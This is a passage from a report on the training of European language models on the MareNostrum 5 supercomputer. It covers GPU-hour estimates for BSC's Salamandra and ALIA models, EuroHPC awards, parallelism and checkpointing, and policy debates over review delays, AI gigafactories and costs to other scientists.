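BSC's own models have 2, 7 and 40 billion parameters. The two smaller ones are called Salamandra, and the largest is called ALIA-40b, after ALIA, Spain's public programme for language models. All three cover 35 European languages and computer code. BSC has released the models, training scripts and settings under a licence that allows commercial use.

BSC's 2025 technical report on Salamandra gives GPU counts and training days, which imply that the 2B model took about 0.22 million GPU hours and the 7B about 0.60 million. Together, these two smaller models used roughly half the computing time of EuroLLM's whole Extreme Scale award.

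The 7B run also helps check the speeds assumed earlier. According to its model card, *Salamandra 7B*, BSC trained it on 12.875 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as EuroLLM used. The formula gives 5.4 × 10²³ operations for this run, the same as for EuroLLM-22B. The run took 600,000 GPU hours, so each GPU averaged about 250 trillion operations per second. If EuroLLM's software ran at a similar speed, EuroLLM-22B took about 600,000 GPU hours, well above the optimistic estimate of 380,000.

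With the same amount of computation, BSC trained a small model on a great deal of text, while EuroLLM trained a model three times the size on less text. The larger model needs more computation each time someone uses it.

The 40B model's GPU hours are harder to estimate. While it was still training, BSC projected that the run would take 215 days. With 2,048 GPUs throughout, it would have used 10.6 million GPU hours, more than EuroLingua-GPT's award. The real figure is probably much lower. The final model card, *ALIA 40b*, reports 9.37 trillion training tokens, which would require about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. At the speed of the 7B run, that is 2.5 million GPU hours, or 51 days on 2,048 GPUs. BSC must have expected to have fewer GPUs for much of the time, or to run them far less efficiently.

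BSC does not appear to have published the final total. Even 2.5 million GPU hours would take up nearly all of the 2.8 million a year that BSC probably controls, so the model may well have needed time from the rest of Spain's share.

### Other awards

A team can do more with a smaller grant by adapting an existing model. Unbabel did this with Tower, for which EuroHPC JU's *Multilingual Adaptation of Large Language Models via Continual Pretraining* lists 32,000 node hours. Unbabel trained a finished model on about 20 billion more tokens. Even for a 70-billion-parameter model, that takes only 6,000 to 11,000 GPU hours, less than a tenth of the award.

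With this approach, Tower won eight of eleven language pairs in human evaluation at the 2024 WMT translation contest, ahead of GPT-4 and Google Translate, according to Martins. He also says that Tower models in four sizes were trained on MareNostrum 5. Some of the early versions must have been trained elsewhere, because a paper on Tower appeared in February 2024, before the machine opened to users. EuroHPC JU's *Tower-v3* describes a second grant of the same size for models that can handle longer texts.

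Several newer award notices have a problem with units. EuroHPC JU's *LAIONsynthscale* lists 4.56 million node hours for a project that generates training data and tests it on models with up to 32 billion parameters. That would be 18.2 million GPU hours, nearly EuroHPC's entire annual share of the partition. But the project's plan adds up to 4.6 million GPU hours, so "node hours" is almost certainly the wrong unit.

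The same mistake may affect two other awards. EuroHPC JU's *Improving the linguistic proficiency of the public open LLM for Basque* lists 129,621 node hours for Latxa, a Basque model that EJIE and the University of the Basque Country want to scale from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters. That figure is close to the 128,000 GPU hours of a standard AI award, which suggests that it is also in GPU hours. EuroHPC JU's *MultiSynt* lists 500,000 node hours for producing artificial training text in 40 languages, but gives no breakdown to check the figure against.

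MultiSynt's published results come from machines other than MareNostrum 5. Idahl and colleagues used about 3.1 million GPU hours on Leonardo to translate English web pages, and trained their test models on LUMI. Across five languages, models trained on the translations needed 72% fewer tokens to match those trained on ordinary web text. Ordinary text still worked better for Norwegian idioms and local knowledge.

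The units are clearer for the other two projects. Fraunhofer's new project, EuroDistil-Compact, trains a small model to imitate larger ones. EuroHPC JU's *EuroDistil-Compact* reports that the team received 80,000 of the 90,000 node hours it requested, and equates the request with 360,000 GPU hours. Multiverse Computing, a Spanish start-up, won 800,000 hours for placing fifth in an EU competition, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*. These were probably GPU hours, as the other winners' prizes were.

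The table converts all the awards to GPU hours. The hours actually used do not appear to be public for any of them.

| Project | Lead | Period | GPU hours awarded | Planned result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower | Unbabel | June 2024 – June 2025 | 128,000 | Adapted multilingual models |
| Tower-v3 | Unbabel | May 2025 – May 2026 | 128,000 | Models with 2–70 billion parameters |
| Competition prize | Multiverse Computing | Not published | 800,000 (probably GPU hours) | A model trained from scratch with quantum-inspired methods |
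| MultiSynt | ellamind | 12 months from December 2025 | 2 million as labelled; 500,000 if mislabelled | Training text in 40 languages |
| Latxa | EJIE | 6 months from February 2026 | Probably 129,621; 518,484 as labelled | A Basque model with 70 billion parameters |
| LAIONsynthscale | Black Forest Labs | 12 months from March 2026 | 4.56 million, correcting the label | Training data and test models |
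| EuroDistil-Compact | Fraunhofer IAIS | August 2026 – February 2027 | 320,000 (360,000 requested) | A model with 3 billion parameters in five languages |

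## Does a shared public supercomputer suit language-model training?

MareNostrum 5 has been good enough to train models with up to 40 billion parameters, and a comparable public machine in Switzerland has trained one with 70 billion. The teams that used MareNostrum 5 complained mainly of interrupted jobs, queues and slow decisions about computing time. People disagree more about whether Europe needs far larger machines, and about what other scientists lose when language models take up so much of MareNostrum 5.

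### Fitting a large model onto small nodes

The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), by BSC's language-model team, describes MareNostrum 5's nodes as "rather atypical" because their H100s have less memory than usual and each node has only four of them, whereas Nvidia's DGX servers commonly have eight. Both differences limit how a team can divide a model that is too big for one GPU.

Tensor parallelism divides a model by splitting every layer, so that each GPU does part of that layer's multiplications. The GPUs must combine their results within every layer, which is practical only over a very fast connection. On MareNostrum 5 that connection is NVLink, which links only the four GPUs inside a node. Pipeline parallelism instead places the first layers on one group of GPUs and the rest on another. Much less data crosses the network, but each group spends part of every step waiting for the other.

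BSC's 2B model did not need to be split across GPUs. The 7B model ran out of memory until the team split it across the four GPUs in each node. For the 40B model, the team combined 4-way tensor parallelism within nodes with a 2-way pipeline across nodes, so one copy of the model occupied eight GPUs in two nodes. On a standard eight-GPU server, the team could have tried 8-way tensor parallelism within one node instead of using a pipeline.

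At 16 bytes per parameter, training the 40B model requires holding about 650 GB of data in memory, but even eight of these GPUs have only 512 GB in total. BSC presumably spread some of that data across several copies of the model, which is a common technique.

The time lost to waiting depends on how many sequences each copy handles per step. The 40B model's batches contained 1,024 sequences. On 2,048 GPUs there is room for 256 copies, so each copy gets four. In the simplest kind of pipeline, two stages need five time slots to process four sequences, and each stage is idle for one of the five, or 20% of the time. On 512 GPUs there are only 64 copies with 16 sequences each, and the idle share falls to 6%. (BSC's table lists 128 copies for the 2,048-GPU set-up, but these would fill only 1,024 GPUs.)

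The team ran short trials with different combinations of settings, each just long enough for the time per step to settle, and kept the fastest combination. It also found that reading text from the shared disks slowed training, so it copied the data into each node's own memory.

Experience on Alps, the Swiss national supercomputer, suggests that four-GPU nodes make training less convenient but don't prevent it. Alps also has four GPUs per node, though with more memory. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and its partners trained Apertus-70B there, also with a 4-way split inside each node. Going from 32 GPUs to 4,096, or 128 times as many, made training about 100 times faster. At the largest scale, each GPU processed 723 tokens per second. By the usual formula,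 that is about 300 trillion operations per second, somewhat better than the 250 trillion in BSC's 7B run.

### Interruptions and queues

BSC began training before MareNostrum 5 opened to other users. Because the machine was new, faulty GPUs were more likely than usual, and staff sometimes needed it for maintenance and performance tests. After it opened, every new training job had to queue until enough nodes were free.

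The number of GPUs also changed with demand. The 7B model occasionally dropped from 512 GPUs to 256, and the 40B model switched between 2,048 and 512. Training can continue on fewer GPUs because the software makes fewer copies of the model and gives each copy more sequences per step. The batch size stays the same, so the model learns in much the same way, only more slowly.

The 40B model may normally have trained on 512 GPUs. The run probably needed 2.5 million GPU hours, which would take a little over 200 days on that many GPUs, close to the 215 days that BSC projected.

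Hardware faults, such as communication timeouts between GPUs, were the most common cause of interruptions at BSC. Martins reported similar trouble with EuroLLM, where communication problems between nodes delayed large jobs. He also mentioned occasional long queues, and short time limits that forced the team to restart jobs often. Overall, though, he reported "no big pain points". He may have softened his wording because he was speaking at EuroHPC's own summit while his largest model still depended on a EuroHPC grant, although he was blunt about other things.

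Checkpoints limit how much work a fault destroys. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model and everything else the software needs to resume training. BSC saved one every 2,000 or 5,000 steps. A step of the 7B run took about 1.4 seconds on average, so checkpoints were 46 minutes or almost two hours apart. On average, a fault destroys half an interval's work, or 200 to 490 GPU hours on 512 GPUs. Even with a fault on each of the run's 49 days, BSC would have lost no more than 4% of its computing time this way.

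The same intervals are riskier for a bigger model. If the 40B run took 215 days, each step lasted about eight seconds, and 2,000 to 5,000 steps took 5 to 12 hours. One fault a day would then waste 10% to 24% of the work.

The Alps team saved much more often, every 250 steps, which at full scale was probably about 25 minutes. It chose the interval with the Young–Daly formula:

best interval ≈ √(2 × time to save × average time between faults).

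If saving holds up training for one minute and a fault occurs every 12 hours, for instance, the best interval is about 38 minutes.

Chained jobs reduce the time lost between one job's end and the next one's start. The team submits several jobs in advance and sets the scheduler to start each one only after the previous one has ended. Each new job continues from the latest checkpoint. On Alps, the scheduler also sent a warning shortly before a job's time limit so that the job could save a final checkpoint. BSC recommends chaining because otherwise someone has to notice that a job has failed and submit a new one by hand. But a chained job may still have to wait for free nodes.

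CSCS dealt with the waiting by giving Apertus special treatment. It moved nodes from one group of users to another to meet release deadlines, and when other urgent work filled most of the machine, it kept enough nodes for Apertus to make some progress. CSCS was well placed to do this because it both operated Alps and granted the time, according to *Apertus* (2025), the model's technical report. On MareNostrum 5, those two roles are separate for outside teams, and an award gives them a number of hours without guaranteeing that 500 GPUs will be free on a particular day.

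The Swiss run had problems despite its special treatment. A bug in the operating system crashed nodes, other users' jobs slowed the shared storage, and a storm interrupted the lake-water cooling. Coles and colleagues conclude that such training is feasible on a general-purpose academic machine but takes "substantial, sustained engineering effort". They had more support than a university group with an ordinary award could count on, with help from CSCS's engineers, Nvidia and the machine's manufacturer, HPE.

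### The six-month wait

Martins was harsher about peer review, saying that AI moves so fast that a six-month wait "kills EU's competitiveness". He wanted EuroHPC to define success, identify the projects that achieve it, and let them continue without a break, for example by renewing their grants automatically.

Proposals for large Extreme Scale grants still take six months to review, according to June slides from EuroHPC (2026). The AI call for researchers is quicker, but its awards are too small for a project like EuroLLM. The main run for EuroLLM-22B probably took nearly five times as many GPU hours as a standard award provides.

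For smaller projects, the quick route comes close to what Martins asked for. Unbabel's second grant for Tower began in May 2025, a month before the first one ended, so the team could keep working by applying again. It is unclear whether current awards last 12 months, as in the June slides, or six, as in the 2025 call text.

Strategic access is the closest a large project can get to renewal, because the Governing Board can extend it, as it did for Destination Earth. OpenEuroLLM has also received strategic access (AI Sweden, *OpenEuroLLM secures strategic access to multiple supercomputers*, 2025). But a team cannot simply apply for it, even with good results.

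EuroLingua-GPT received a very large award and has apparently released no model, which is a good argument for tying large grants to results. A review halfway through could have moved unused computing time to a team that needed it. Fully automatic renewal is harder to defend because the supply of time is fixed, so every renewed grant leaves less for newcomers. Martins's own project would also have been among the first to benefit from automatic renewal.

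An alternative is to combine several small awards on different machines, which Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) tried in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* with Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in the United States. They argue that the awards supercomputing centres currently make are too small for training a language model. This is a fair description of the smaller awards, but too sweeping as a general claim, given what EuroLLM did with one Extreme Scale grant.

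Their method avoids constant communication between sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for 100 steps, then sends its changes to a central server, which averages them and returns an updated model. The server also hands out the training text in blocks. If a site drops out, its unfinished blocks go to the others. In a run of almost 24 hours, sites dropped out four times, and no text was lost or used twice.

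Training across sites produced a worse model. After 20,000 steps, the 0.6-billion-parameter test model reached a perplexity of 34.7 across three sites, against 28.2 on one machine. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) A two-site run reached only 37.5 and took almost 20 hours instead of less than six. Larger models would also require sending more data between sites. The test model's updates were about 1.4 GB each, and those of a model the size of EuroLLM-22B would be about 45 GB. OpenEuroLLM has time on four machines, and will probably do better to train different models on different machines than to spread one model across all of them.

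### Are public machines too small?

EU institutions think even their best AI Factories are too small for the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025) says the largest will have up to 25,000 advanced AI processors, enough only for "middle-range AI models". It estimates that the next generation of leading models will need at least three to four times as many. The Commission therefore proposed AI gigafactories, which EuroHPC describes as having more than 100,000 processors each. The Council of the European Union adopted the amendment in January 2026.

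MareNostrum 5 is well below even the lower figure. With the 2026 upgrade it will have 6,400 GPUs, about a quarter of the number planned for the largest AI Factories, and many other users need those GPUs.

Apertus-70B was nevertheless trained on a public supercomputer, Alps. The main run, on 15 trillion tokens, took about three months and more than 6 million GPU hours, using up to 4,096 of the 10,752 GPUs in Alps's main partition. At the speed of BSC's 7B run, the same training would take about 7 million GPU hours on MareNostrum 5, which EuroLingua-GPT's award would have covered. MareNostrum 5 is therefore big enough for a model of this size if one team can have around a third of EuroHPC's annual share.

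Despite its size, Apertus was not a leading model, as its low score in EuroLLM's knowledge test showed. The Commission is also right that the next step up is expensive. A model that needs ten times as much computation as Apertus-70B would take two and a half years to train at the Swiss pace. On 25,000 similar GPUs, it would take just over three months, but only if it used the whole machine, which is hardly possible at a centre that also has to serve start-ups and scientists.

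The case for gigafactories is weaker for the largest models the Commission mentions, which have hundreds of trillions of parameters. Training a conventional model with 100 trillion parameters on as much text as Apertus was trained on would take 9 × 10²⁷ operations, or nearly three years on 100,000 processors each four times as fast as the H100s in BSC's 7B run. Designs that use only some of their parameters for each token would need less computation. The Commission also does not define "middle-range", and it proposed the gigafactories without an impact assessment, on the grounds that the amendment was narrowly targeted.

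AI companies have mostly argued about who will control the new sites. The European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 AI entrepreneurs, supports the plan in *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026). It wants priority for European start-ups, small firms and research institutions, and it wants EuroHPC JU to reject consortia dominated by large non-European cloud companies. The Forum's members stand to gain from such rules. One member, AI Sweden, is a partner in both EuroLingua-GPT and OpenEuroLLM.

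### What other scientists lose

A GPU hour spent on a language model cannot be used for a simulation. EuroLingua-GPT's award alone was 45% of a year's EuroHPC time on the ACC partition. Simulation scientists do not appear to have published an estimate of the work they have lost on MareNostrum 5. The losses probably fall on groups whose software needs GPUs, because language-model training barely uses the general-purpose nodes.

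When the Commission proposed AI Factories, EuroHPC JU's director, Anders Jensen, said that the new machines could either serve both AI and science or target AI and be "not as suitable for science", according to Science|Business' *Commission proposes ‘artificial intelligence factories’ in bid to give start-ups access*. AI chips increasingly devote their circuits to arithmetic that is too imprecise for many simulations. The Barcelona upgrade targets AI. It could still help scientists if language-model teams move to it and free up the older GPUs.

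Large AI projects can also disrupt other users' work without taking their computing hours. While converting its text into tokens, the Apertus team put so much load on Alps's shared storage that other users had trouble with their files. When someone used the centre to check large numbers of websites, the traffic looked like a cyberattack to internet providers, which could have blocked the centre's addresses and cut off other research. But AI projects did not always get priority, and competing work for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for scientific computing, was one of the things that affected the Apertus schedule.

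Future policy may favour companies further. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025), a November draft, would let countries offer EuroHPC JU spare computing time on their AI Factories. That time would go primarily to start-ups and small firms.

### Would cloud capacity be better?

Martins recommended supercomputers for training and outside cloud providers for inference. Training occupies a fixed set of GPUs for weeks, while a chatbot has to answer within seconds and its number of users changes by the minute.

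In *AI Factories*, Garcia Lopez, Barcelona Pons and colleagues (2025) agree that supercomputers suit long training runs and that job queues make them a poor base for public services. They add that AI developers, who are used to cloud software, find supercomputers hard to use. But the group, which includes a BSC researcher, would bring cloud technology into the supercomputing centres instead of leaving inference to outside firms. Ordinary users would work through a cloud system, experts would keep the traditional one, and each system could borrow the other's idle GPUs. Outside clouds would serve as an extension.

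BSC's upgrade partly achieves this by adding a partition for inference. But if that partition cannot share GPUs with the rest of the machine, expensive chips can sit idle in one part while users queue for another, as Garcia Lopez and colleagues warn.

None of these critics proposes renting cloud GPUs for pretraining. Spreading BSC's total of EUR 202 million for MareNostrum 5 over five years of ACC time at 80% use gives a cost of about EUR 1.30 per GPU hour. This is an overestimate because the total also covers the general-purpose partition. Renting would have to cost less than that to save public money, although a team might pay more to start at once and keep all its GPUs until training ends.

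In slides from January, EuroHPC (2026) put total investment in supercomputers and AI Factories at around EUR 10 billion for 2021 to 2027. The EU's auditors have yet to judge whether this money has been well spent. Their earlier report on the EU's AI strategy criticised the Commission for a lack of checks on projects after they ended, according to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024). The awards on MareNostrum 5 are similarly hard to check, because outsiders cannot see how many of the awarded hours the teams used.

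A European Court of Auditors special report on AI and supercomputing, due in 2027, will examine whether EU investments are helping the European AI industry to grow, according to the Court's *2026+ Work Programme*. Industry growth is a narrow measure for MareNostrum 5, which also serves climate scientists and university teams building free models.
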